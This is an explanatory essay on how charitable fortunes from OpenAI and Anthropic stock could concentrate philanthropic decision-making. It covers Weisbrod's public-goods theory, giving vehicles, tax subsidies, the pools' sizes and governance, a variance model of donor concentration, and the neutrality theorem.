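# Philanthropic Concentration from AI Fortunes and Its Effects on Pluralism in Public Goods

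## What public goods are and why private giving pays for some of them

Philanthropy is private money that people give away for public purposes. Individuals, foundations, estates and companies in the United States gave about $593 billion in 2024, roughly 2 percent of the national economy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026). Part of that money pays for public goods, which are things that many people can benefit from at once and that are hard to charge for, such as basic research or clean air. Philanthropy is concentrated when a few people control a large share of the money. Concentration has drawn new attention because shares in a few AI companies have created some of the largest pools of charitable money on record, controlled by a small number of founders, boards and employees.

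### Free riding

Ten households share a dark lane. A street lamp would cost $1,000, and each household would pay up to $200 to have the light, so the lamp is worth $2,000 to them in total. But the lamp would light the lane for everyone, including those who didn't pay. If one household refuses to contribute and the other nine pay about $111 each, it gets the same light for free. Every household can reason this way, and if enough of them do, the lamp won't be built. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it is the usual argument for having governments fund public goods through compulsory taxes.

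The households could also get light without taxes. Each could buy a flashlight, which is worse for the lane as a whole but fully under its owner's control. Or a rich neighbor who would happily pay $1,500 for the light could buy the lamp herself, and her neighbors would benefit for free. Great wealth can make the free-rider problem disappear, which is a point in favor of large donors. But the rich neighbor also decides where the lamp stands and how late it burns, and because the light is shared, everybody on the lane lives with her choice.

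### Why nonprofits exist at all

Economist Burton Weisbrod's *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy* (1972, usually cited by its 1975 publication as a book chapter) explains why charities supply public goods even though governments can tax. Much later work starts from its answer. In his example, seven voters split the cost of a public good equally and choose the amount by majority vote. Suppose, for illustration, that they want the town to spend $10, $20, $30, $40, $60, $90 and $200 a head on parks. The town will spend $40, because four of the seven would vote down anything higher and four would vote down anything lower. The middle voter gets what she wants, three people pay for more than they want, and three get less than they would gladly pay for.

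The three who want less can move away, lobby or put up with it. The three who want more can set up a smaller government of their own, such as a county or city that adds parks to the national ones. They can buy private substitutes, and Weisbrod's examples include shipboard radar in place of lighthouses, air filters in place of clean air, and sprinklers in place of fire brigades. Or they can form a voluntary organization that supplies more of the shared good. Voluntary organizations still suffer from free riding, but Weisbrod thought people give anyway, out of social pressure, for the satisfaction of it, or for the esteem of having their name on a hospital wing. His argument doesn't depend much on the exact voting rule, only on a political process that leaves many people dissatisfied.

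On this account, nonprofits exist because people want different things. If all seven voters had the same taste, there would be no gap for a charity to fill. Weisbrod added that people differ in which goods they want, as well as how much, and suggested that economists speak of water-sports enthusiasts' public goods or "Catholic public goods", meaning goods that many people share but only within some group. Most of the value of private giving therefore comes from variety among givers. Donors who wanted exactly what the median voter wants would duplicate what the government provides, while donors who all shared some other taste would serve that taste well but do nothing for other minorities.

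Weisbrod's model has a gap when wealth is concentrated, because it assumes that dissatisfied voters can each afford to pay for what they lack. If the seventh voter holds nearly all the spare cash in town, the private parks will be the ones she likes, and voters five and six will get only what she shares with them. The other residents can't just ignore her gift either, since, as Weisbrod pointed out, the same thing can be a public good for some people and a public "bad" for others.

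Weisbrod offered what he called scraps of evidence for the theory. In sixteenth-century England, private charity paid for schools, hospitals, toll-free roads and harbor cleaning when the government did very little of this. This fits the order he expected, in which a minority pays first and a majority may take over later. Among American hospitals with under 50 beds in 1969, 80.3 percent of public ones and 78.5 percent of nonprofit ones ran an emergency department, compared with 58.7 percent of for-profit ones, so in this respect the nonprofits looked more like governments than businesses.

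Later tests only weakly support the theory's prediction that places with more diverse populations will have larger nonprofit sectors. Lu (2017), in *Does Population Heterogeneity Really Matter to Nonprofit Sector Size?*, pooled 491 estimates of that relationship from 37 studies. Of these, 265 were positive and 194 negative, and the average correlation was small, between 0.02 and 0.15. One likely reason is that diversity leaves more demands unmet but also reduces the money available to meet them, since other research finds that people in diverse places trust each other less and give less. Paarlberg and Zuhlke, in *Revisiting the Theory of Government Failure in the Face of Heterogeneous Demands*, tested the proposed mechanism, in which diversity shrinks government funding and nonprofits grow in response. They found instead that diversity went with larger government, and larger government with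 more nonprofits. Weisbrod's argument therefore predicts the size of the nonprofit sector poorly, but it holds up better as an account of what private money can do that a majority vote can't.

### Three things people mean by pluralism

Full pluralism in funding means that many independent decision-makers with different values pay for public goods, so no single view determines what gets support. In practice, people use the word to mean many decision-makers, many causes, or many values. These often occur together, so it is easy to miss cases where they don't.

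Deciders are the people or bodies who can approve a grant without asking anybody else. A simple count of them is misleading when their budgets differ a lot. If one donor supplies 80 percent of a field's money and twenty others supply 1 percent each, the field has 21 deciders. A better measure is the effective number of deciders, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared budget shares. In this example it is about 1.6, so the field is nearly as concentrated as one with a single funder.

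Suppose 500 families have kept a town's hospital going, and they stop giving when a new foundation takes over the bill. The foundation also pays for an orchestra and a river cleanup. Judged only by the number of causes, meaning the things the money pays for, funding would seem to have become more plural, because the town now has three causes instead of one. But a single foundation now makes the decisions that 500 families used to make.

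The number of people deciding can also rise without adding any variety of values. A foundation might practice regranting, which means giving its budget to other people who choose the final recipients. If it picks twenty of them from its own circle of friends, all twenty will share one outlook. Conversely, funders with different values may support the same project. After a flood, a Catholic order, a labor union and a secular foundation may all pay to rebuild the same clinic, for different reasons.

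Weisbrod's argument depends most directly on variety in values, because differences in what people want create the gap that private giving fills. Values are also the hardest of the three to observe. The number of deciders matters partly as insurance. One broad-minded donor can support a great variety of work, but all of it then depends on that donor staying broad-minded and rich.

### The vehicles

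Rich Americans rarely fund public goods only by writing checks. They can also use several legal vehicles, which differ in who controls the money, how quickly it must be paid out and how much outsiders can find out about it.

| Vehicle | Who decides | Required yearly payout | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | A board that the donor usually picks and often sits on | About 5 percent of assets | Each grant, the assets and the major donors |
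| Public charity | Its own board; a big donor may have influence but seldom control | None in most cases | Finances and grants, without donors' names |
| Donor-advised fund | The sponsoring charity in law, the donor in practice | None | The sponsor's list of grants, without the account behind each one |
| Philanthropic LLC | The owner | None | Whatever the owner chooses to publish |
| Political nonprofit | A board that a founding donor may pick | None | Spending and grants, without donors' names |

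A private foundation is a charity that gets its money mainly from one donor, family or company. Congress set the strictest rules for these foundations, including limits on how much of a business they may own and a penalty tax on lobbying. Public charities, such as universities and food banks, face looser rules because they have broad public support or a structure that qualifies them.

The donor-advised fund (DAF) falls between the two. It is an account at a public charity, often one that a financial firm set up. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The Congressional Research Service reports general agreement that sponsors follow those recommendations with few exceptions. The Annual DAF Report 2025, as quoted by TaxProf Blog, counted 3.56 million accounts holding $326.45 billion in 2024, and they paid out 25.3 percent of their assets that year. That is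 far above the foundations' 5 percent, but it is an average, so some large accounts could still pay out nothing for years.

A philanthropic LLC is an ordinary company that its owner uses for giving. It can make grants, invest in startups or pay for political advocacy, and its tax returns are private. But the owner gets no charitable deduction for putting money into the company, only for what it passes on to a charity. Political nonprofits (501(c)(4) social welfare organizations) may lobby without limit and may spend on elections as long as that is not their main activity. Gifts to them are not deductible either.

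Donors can use several of these at once and move money between some of them. For instance, a foundation can give to a DAF, and critics complain that this hides the final recipient. Concentration is harder to measure as a result, because outsiders can easily add up foundation grants but cannot trace a DAF grant to its donor or see most of what an LLC does.

### What the public treasury adds

Weisbrod thought that a majority of voters could sensibly agree to subsidize private giving. In the parks example, the middle voter doesn't want to pay her full share for more than $40 of park, but she would still enjoy some extra park if the voters who want more covered most of the cost. So she joins them in voting for a partial subsidy. The United States provides one mainly through the tax deduction for charitable gifts, and donors who give shares that have gone up in value get a second benefit.

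Suppose a donor earns $50 million of ordinary income in 2026 and gives $10 million of publicly traded shares to a public charity or her donor-advised fund (DAF). She founded the company, so the shares cost her almost nothing, and she has held them for more than a year.

She may deduct their full market value, minus a new floor of 0.5 percent of income that applies to all donors. Her floor is $250,000, which leaves $9.75 million. She is in the 37 percent bracket, but since January 2026 her deduction has been worth only 35 cents on the dollar. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026) explains that top-bracket taxpayers must reduce their deductions by two thirty-sevenths, which lowers the tax saved on each dollar of the original deduction from 37 cents to 35. Her income tax falls by $3.41 million.

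By giving the shares away, she also avoids the capital gains tax she would have owed if she had sold them, which is 23.8 percent of nearly the whole $10 million, or $2.38 million. The charity can sell them tax free. The two benefits total $5.79 million, so the federal treasury has covered about 58 percent of the gift. The donor is $4.21 million poorer than if she had sold the shares and kept the proceeds.

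That figure depends on what she would otherwise have done. If she would have held the shares until she died, no capital gains tax would have been due, since it doesn't apply to gains made before the owner's death. The forgone income tax is then $3.41 million, about 34 percent of the gift, although the shares might have faced the 40 percent estate tax on wealth above $15 million.

The treasury also covers a smaller share of a gift that is very large relative to the donor's income. Donors can deduct gifts of shares to public charities only up to 30 percent of their income in any year, and they can carry the excess forward for only five more years. If the same donor gives $1 billion, she can deduct around $15 million a year for six years, which saves her roughly $31 million. She also avoids $238 million in capital gains tax, a saving that has no cap. Together, these savings put the treasury's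 share at about 27 percent. For founders whose fortunes are much larger than their yearly income, most of the subsidy therefore comes from the untaxed gain.

The tax benefit also depends on who receives the shares. A donor can deduct gifts of shares to a private foundation only up to 20 percent of her income each year. If the company has not yet gone public, she can deduct only what she paid for shares she gives to a foundation, but she can deduct the market value of shares she gives to a DAF. This gives the founder of a private company a strong reason to prefer a DAF. A donor who gives shares to a political nonprofit gets no deduction but still avoids the capital gains tax.

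The charitable deduction's value to the public depends on how much extra giving it produces, because some of the money would have gone to charity anyway. The Congressional Research Service reviewed studies of how donors respond to taxes and chose a mid-range estimate that giving falls by about 5 percent when its after-tax cost rises by 10 percent. The studies' estimates range from almost no response to slightly more than one-for-one, and the results for the very rich are especially inconsistent. If the mid-range estimate is right, the deduction brings in less extra giving than it costs in revenue.

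The subsidy also varies widely between donors. Most taxpayers take a flat standard deduction, and from 2026 a single person who does so can also deduct up to $1,000 of gifts. Someone in the 12 percent bracket who gives $1,000 saves $120 in tax, or 12 cents per dollar, compared with the founder's 58 cents. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, estimates that in 2026 the top 1 percent of taxpayers by income will receive 63.5 percent of the benefit from the charitable deduction, and the top 0.1 percent will receive 39.4 percent. According to the Congressional Research Service, this tilts the subsidy toward the health, education and arts charities that richer donors favor, and away from religion and human services.

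## Who holds the AI fortunes and what they plan to fund

Like the shares the founder gave away in the tax example, most of the new AI charity money is stock that cost its owners almost nothing. The stock is in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its value changes with investors' views of AI, so any figure needs a date and a share price. The table uses OpenAI's value at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's closing price of $87.64 on November 23, 2026, its third day on the stock market.

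| Pool | Value | Who decides | Binding? | Earliest large spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | The foundation's board | Yes, a charity already owns the stake | Now |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Not settled; Anthropic owns the fund | The shares are in the fund, but the company controls it | No timetable |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $118 billion | Each of seven founders | No | Part in spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
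| Anthropic employees' pledged shares and company match | $70 billion | Each participating employee | Firmer than the founders' pledge | Mostly spring 2027 |

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it finished turning its business into a for-profit company, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and a stake of about 26 percent. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes figures that The New York Times reported from the foundation's first tax filing since the change. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. It is now the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University, the Lilly Endowment and the Gates Foundation.

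OpenAI isn't publicly traded, so the $167 billion is an estimate. If 26 percent was worth $140.2 billion, the whole company was worth about $540 billion. The Times wrote that the stake had almost certainly gained value in 2026 as OpenAI's valuation rose.

The foundation granted about $41 million in 2025 to more than 200 organizations, or roughly $200,000 each. That is 0.02 percent of its $167 billion in year-end assets, though the comparison is a little unfair because the foundation had owned the stake for only about two months. Over eight months of 2026, it approved $1 billion in grant commitments, equal to 0.6 percent of those assets, and it has paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site. A private foundation of that size would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation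 isn't a private foundation and has no such minimum.

This pool has the firmest legal commitment to charity, because a charity already owns the asset and can't hand it back to founders or investors. The board chooses what to fund and when, but it must turn stock into cash before making very large grants. Whether a charity should keep so much of its wealth in one company is a separate legal question.

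### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own fund on October 18, 2026, a month before its initial public offering (IPO). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put the fund's holding at 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company on a fully diluted basis, which counts options and other promised shares. The holding was worth about $50 billion at the last private price, $70 billion at the IPO price of $83, and $74 billion on November 23.

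Under Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may also add another 2 percent of the company to the fund for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first increase at $124.50 a share. At that price the original shares would be worth about $105 billion and the extra 2 percent more than $40 billion. A 42 percent rise in the share price from its November 23 level could therefore double the fund's value.

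But the board doesn't have to add anything. The published wording also doesn't make clear whether the second step would come at $166, which adds another 50% of the baseline, or at about $187, which is 50% above the first step. Anthropic has promised more detail on these milestones.

The fund is a philanthropic LLC that Anthropic wholly owns, so no payout or disclosure rules apply to it. The company said it preferred this form to a charity for flexibility, and ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political donations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money. AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control" (quoted by the Associated Press in ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI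 companies are sketching plans*, 2026).

For now, control of the fund runs through Anthropic's own board. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that registered its shares for sale, describes an unusual way of choosing that board. An LLC of the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reported from the final prospectus that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects three. The founders can therefore fill three seats by themselves. The trustees pick their own successors.

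People without a stake in the company are therefore entitled to choose most of the board that would decide on the extra 2 percent, but the founders may have more say. In early October, before the IPO, the trust had filled only three of its four seats (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), and the chief executive, co-founder Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them.

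### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah, have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their personal equity. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The title's $80 billion estimate is based on the last private price, about $59 a share. At the $83 offer price, the pledge comes to $112 billion, an average of $16 billion per founder, and at $87.64 it comes to about $118 billion.

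Neither investors nor charities can rely on the founders' pledges, which Anthropic described in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, without legal force. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They may give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds (DAFs) or other vehicles, so a founder could arguably keep the pledge by moving shares into a DAF and leaving them there for decades.

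Founders often keep their shares because the shares carry their votes, but Anthropic's founders have less reason to do so. A founder remains a member of the LLC that holds the special share as long as they keep 2 percent of the ordinary voting shares they held at the IPO, so they could give away 98 percent and still help cast the controlling vote. This makes the pledge easier to keep. In his January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The pledge addresses his wealth, but he could fulfill it and give up little power over the company.

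### Employees' shares and the company match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation program, Canelakes reported. The company matches longer-serving employees' pledged shares three to one and newer employees' one to one. If a longer-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares at $87.64 each, or $87,640, Anthropic adds 3,000 shares, so $350,560 is set to go to charity. The same pledge from a newer employee would total $175,280 with the match.

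TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw $53 billion in matches. The average match is therefore about 2.3 to 1, which suggests that longer-serving staff own roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock. At $87.64 a share, the pledges and matches total about $70 billion.

About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, or some 2,650 people, take part in its donation match, and their average pledge before matching is around $8 million. Pledges probably vary widely, since early staff tend to hold far more stock than recent hires. If the match goes to the charity the employee chooses, as matches usually do, each participant directs several times what they give up. Anthropic also works with providers of donor-advised funds, such as Daffy, so some of the money may be slow to reach working charities.

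### How many people decide

Anthropic says its fund and the earlier pledges together commit roughly 20 percent of its shares to the public good. The figures above add up to about 18 percent, worth around $262 billion on November 23. Adding the OpenAI Foundation's stake brings the four pools to about $430 billion.

The effective number of deciders for that money is about 5. This counts each company's pool as one decider and divides the founders' pledge evenly among seven people and the employees' money evenly among 2,650. If the founders gave as a group, the number would fall to about 4. The employee program spreads decisions more than its size suggests. Without it, the number would be under 4 even if every founder decided alone.

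### Other AI-linked fortunes

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. A spokesperson said the couple moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story republished by AsiaOne. The size of the stake isn't public. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their results, to $1 billion.

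Elon Musk's foundation has about $16 billion, and most of its 2025 giving went to another Musk nonprofit, *Fortune* reported in November 2026. Only part of his wealth comes from AI. The same is true of the large shareholders of Google and Amazon, even though Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic and Amazon owns 14.6 percent. Nvidia's chips are more central to the AI boom, but its shareholders give through many separate vehicles. The $430 billion excludes all these fortunes because any single figure for their charitable part would require a lot of guesswork.

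### How much could arrive each year

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published the best-known estimate in a blog post in May 2026. She started from the roughly $370 billion that people and institutions with stakes in leading US AI companies intended to give away, at the valuations of the time. She assumed they would spend 10 percent of it each year, or $37 billion.

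Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to TechCrunch, so $37 billion would add about 6 percent. The $37 billion would also exceed the $24 billion increase in US giving from 2024, if the $593 billion figure for that year is comparable.

Her starting sum now looks cautious, since the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic pools alone came to more than $370 billion in November. The 10 percent annual payout is much less certain. It is twice the minimum for private foundations but less than half the average for DAFs, so it isn't unreasonable for people who want to give quickly. But a pool that pays out 10 percent a year shrinks unless its investments grow, and with no growth the yearly sum would fall from $37 billion to under $18 billion by the eighth year.

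The OpenAI Foundation is the only one of the four pools with a spending record. At 10 percent it would pay out $16.7 billion a year, but it committed $1 billion over eight months, a rate of $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9 percent, and has not yet paid all of that. If all four pools spent at 0.9 percent, they would provide about $4 billion a year, a little over a tenth of Ransohoff's estimate. The foundation was still hiring and setting its priorities in 2026, so its spending may well speed up.

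### Reasons to expect less

The Anthropic money cannot all arrive at once because of lockups, agreements that stop insiders from selling or transferring shares for some time after an IPO. Most Anthropic holders have a lockup of up to 180 days, which could end sooner once the company reports results for the first quarter of 2027. The founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days and could also end early, and some of their shares can be sold or transferred at around 180 days.

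The share price could also fall before then. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17 that day, $88.91 the next and $87.64 the following Monday. The three Anthropic pools contain about 3 billion shares, so every $10 change in the price adds or removes about $30 billion. By December 4 the shares had risen to about 45 percent above the offer price, or about $120, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that price the three pools would be worth around $360 billion, and the shares would be a few dollars below the price at which the board may enlarge the fund.

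Donors also have to find buyers for their shares. The company sold 980 million shares in its IPO, the largest on record, and the three pools hold three times as many. If a donor gives stock directly to a charity, the charity has to find the buyers instead. Even donors who wanted to give quickly would probably need years to turn this much stock into grants.

Some of the delay comes from the giving itself. Turning charitable money into actual work is "not an automatic step," said Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with science projects. Ransohoff argued in her post that the country lacks enough people and organizations able to use so much money well. Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that $50 billion would pay for 200,000 grants of $250,000 each, in a country with more than 1.5 million charities, most of them tiny. On that view,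 there are plenty of places to put the money, but too few organizations that technology donors find impressive.

Past pledges give another reason for doubt. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, finds that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Another of Ransohoff's readers wrote that fewer billionaires are joining the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of one's wealth. A third said that fundraisers rarely see large gifts from people who get rich in technology before the age of 40 or 50, and recalled a young Bill Gates explaining at dinner that he would turn to giving after he had built Microsoft, which he did. These are anecdotes from a comment section, but they fit Soskis's view, and the Gates story suggests that many years can pass between earning and giving even when the donor keeps his word.

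Soskis thinks AI donors may give sooner than the industrialists or the first internet billionaires did, because their wealth comes with a sense of "extreme peril" and great promise. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, also expects younger donors to move fast, although he has an interest in saying so. The employee match encourages early giving too, because it rewards people for committing shares now.

### What the donors say they will support

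The OpenAI Foundation has three programs. The first uses AI to speed up diagnosis, treatment and cures. The second, AI resilience, supports technical work to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. The foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board in September 2026. The third program, for civil society and philanthropy, aims to help communities around the world benefit from AI. Its recent announcements covered public health data and AI forecasts for small farmers. All three programs involve AI in some way, and they offer little to people who think the world mainly needs more nurses or cheaper housing.

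Anthropic has said less about its plans. Its fund "might explore" large gifts to established nonprofits or direct payments to "specific populations", and the company's only example was workers who lose out when AI disrupts the labor market. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund but said it was hard to discuss something "so abstract". He also warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier tech donors who assumed that success in business made them wise givers.

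The company's existing gifts, which it makes outside the fund, are more concrete. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's economic effects. It has promised Bay Area nonprofits $50 million through a donor-advised fund that the San Francisco Foundation hosts, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, the charity GLIDE, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy program. It also pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 400 host organizations will each get a $10,000 grant and free use of Claude. Those grants total about $4 million for the first 400 hosts, so most of the $150 million will pay for the fellows and the program. Anthropic has also given $40 million to a group that advocates for AI safeguards, which is political spending rather than charity.

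Anthropic's founders have only hinted at what they plan to fund. Daniela Amodei said in May that she expected the company's success to bring more support for disease research and for sharing prosperity around the world. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for children, but neither he nor the company has given an amount.

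What the employees will fund is mostly unknown, and the evidence is mostly about what charities hope. Nonprofits in fields from global health to animal welfare are preparing to approach them, and philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing has influenced many tech donors, called this a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty. Of all these donors, only Coefficient Giving has a long record. It has funded global health, animal welfare, AI safety and groups that promote effective altruism (EA).

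### Ties to effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever evidence and reasoning suggest they do the most good. If most of the new donors shared its outlook, thousands of employees might still give somewhat like a single funder.

Coefficient Giving, whose main donors were early backers of Anthropic, funds the effective altruism (EA) community. Kaplan recalls that he and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students with no money to give, spent a car ride discussing which charitable causes "could do the most good". EA centers on that question, although many people ask it without joining the movement.

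Shultz (2026) wrote in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the IPO had enriched many staff who were effective altruists, openly or not, or at least "EA-curious". This is one journalist's impression, not a count. One of Ransohoff's readers said from experience that it was extremely hard to raise money from effective altruists for a nonprofit that didn't quite fit their approach. If that is typical, an EA-leaning donor group would pass over many ordinary charities even with $70 billion to spend.

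However, food banks, a toy program and children's savings accounts are not typical EA causes, and nothing in the OpenAI Foundation's three programs ties it to the movement. The link to EA is therefore well documented for Moskovitz and Tuna, plausible but unmeasured for Anthropic's staff and founders, and weak for the largest pool.

The employees' choices may stay hard to measure even after the lockups end. Outsiders will be able to see that Daffy sent money to a malaria charity or a museum, but not whether an Anthropic engineer chose the recipient.

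## How concentration changes which causes are funded

Nobody knows yet which causes the AI donors will fund, but a small model is enough to work out how much the number of decision-makers matters compared with how similar they are.

### Donors, causes and luck

Donor i controls a share s_i of all the money and gives a fraction v_ij of it to cause j. The shares s_i add up to 1, so the cause's share of the total is the sum of s_i × v_ij over all donors. If a foundation with 60 percent of the money gives a tenth of its budget to malaria, and a family with the other 40 percent gives half of its budget, malaria gets 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 26 percent of the total.

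Who gets rich is partly luck, so the model treats each donor's taste as a random draw around some average. The variance, σ², measures how widely the draws spread. Its square root, σ, is roughly the typical gap between one donor's fraction and the average. The correlation, ρ, measures how far donors' tastes move together. It is 0 if one donor's taste tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if they all want the same thing. The share of the money that a cause ends up with then has a variance of

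σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

where H is the sum of the squared budget shares, so 1/H is the effective number of deciders.

The formula is the sum of two kinds of term. Each donor contributes s_i²σ², and these terms sum to σ²H. Each ordered pair of different donors contributes the product of their shares times ρσ². Because the shares add up to 1, the products of shares sum to 1 − H, so the pair terms sum to ρσ²(1 − H). The total is σ²[H + ρ(1 − H)], which rearranges into the line above.

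The ρ term reflects the taste that donors share, so it does not change when the money is spread among more of them. The (1 − ρ)H term comes from their individual quirks, which cancel out as the money spreads because one donor's passion for opera offsets another's indifference to it. The table shows the typical gap, in percentage points, between the share of money a cause gets and the average taste for it when σ is 20 percentage points.

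| Donors with equal budgets | Independent tastes (ρ = 0) | Similar tastes (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 15.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| 1 million | 0.02 | 14.1 |

Going from five donors to a hundred removes most of the gap if their tastes are independent, but going from five to a million removes less than a point and a half if their tastes are similar. A group of donors produces the same variance as 1/[ρ + (1 − ρ)H] independent donors with equal budgets, and this number can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, any number of donors will produce at least as much variance as two independent donors with equal budgets.

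In this model, concentration makes a cause's funding less predictable without changing its expected share. Malaria's expected share is the same with one donor as with a million, but with one donor the actual share is much more likely to be far above or below that.

### Five deciders, or fewer than two

At Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share, the four AI pools come to about $415 billion.

| Decider | Budget | Share of the total | Contribution to H |
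|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | 40.2% | 0.162 |
| Anthropic's fund | $70 billion | 16.9% | 0.028 |
| Seven founders | $16 billion each | 3.9% each | 0.010 together |
| About 2,600 employees | $25 million each | 0.006% each | 0.00001 together |

H is about 0.20, so the effective number of deciders is about five, as it was at the November 23 share price. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for four-fifths of H.

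That count treats Anthropic's fund and its founders as eight separate decision-makers, which may overstate their independence because the founders have voting power in the company that owns the fund. If the fund and the founders acted as one, the effective number would fall to about 2.8.

Similar preferences among donors further reduce the effective number of independent donors. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) also reports ties to effective altruism at Anthropic, which are a reason to think ρ is above zero, though nobody has measured it. With the fund and founders still counted separately, the effective number would be 1.7 if ρ were 0.5 for every pair of donors, and about 3.6 if ρ were 0.1.

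Using a single ρ for everyone is probably wrong, because the OpenAI Foundation's programs have little connection to effective altruism. If ρ is 0.5 among the Anthropic decision-makers and zero between them and the foundation, the result is again 2.8.

The dollar values are also uncertain because they come from different dates. The foundation's is from the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and Anthropic's is from November 2026. Using Olson's October 2026 estimate of about $130 billion for the foundation's stake would raise the effective number from 5 to about 6. If the foundation's holdings have grown by half since the end of 2025, the effective number falls to about 3.6.

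The model can also be used to test one remedy, which is to split the OpenAI Foundation into 167 funds of $1 billion, each with its own board. If the boards' tastes were independent, the effective number for the whole $415 billion would rise from 5 to 25. If ρ were 0.5 throughout, it would rise only from 1.7 to 1.9. Who picks the boards therefore matters more than how many boards there are.

### When donors react to one another

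So far each donor's fractions have stayed fixed whatever other donors do, but real donors notice when a cause already has enough money. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian worked out the consequences in 1986, building on a 1983 result by Peter Warr. Under their neutrality theorem, moving wealth between people who already give to a public good doesn't change how much of it they collectively provide.

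Suppose two neighbors have $90,000 each and share a park. Each wants the park's budget to equal half the sum of her own wealth and the other's gift, so each gives $30,000. The park gets $60,000, and each neighbor keeps $60,000. If $20,000 then moves from the first neighbor to the second, the first cuts her gift to $10,000 and the second raises hers to $50,000. The park still gets $60,000, and each neighbor still has $60,000 left to spend.

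Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, proved a version of the theorem in a few lines. The park budget a giver wants depends only on the sum of her wealth and other people's gifts, so any budget implies a particular sum for each giver. In the example, that sum must be twice the park budget, G. Adding the two neighbors' sums gives 4G = $180,000 + G, where $180,000 is their combined wealth, so G is $60,000. The budget depends on the neighbors' total wealth, not on how much each woman has.

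The neutrality theorem holds only under strict conditions. Donors must care about the total given and get no pleasure from having given it themselves, and each must take the others' gifts as fixed when deciding her own. Wealth must move only among people who already give, and nobody may lose so much that she stops giving. Prices must also stay fixed. According to *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, neutrality fails when donors take account of how their own gifts affect prices, which is a real possibility for a donor rich enough to hire a large share of a small field's researchers.

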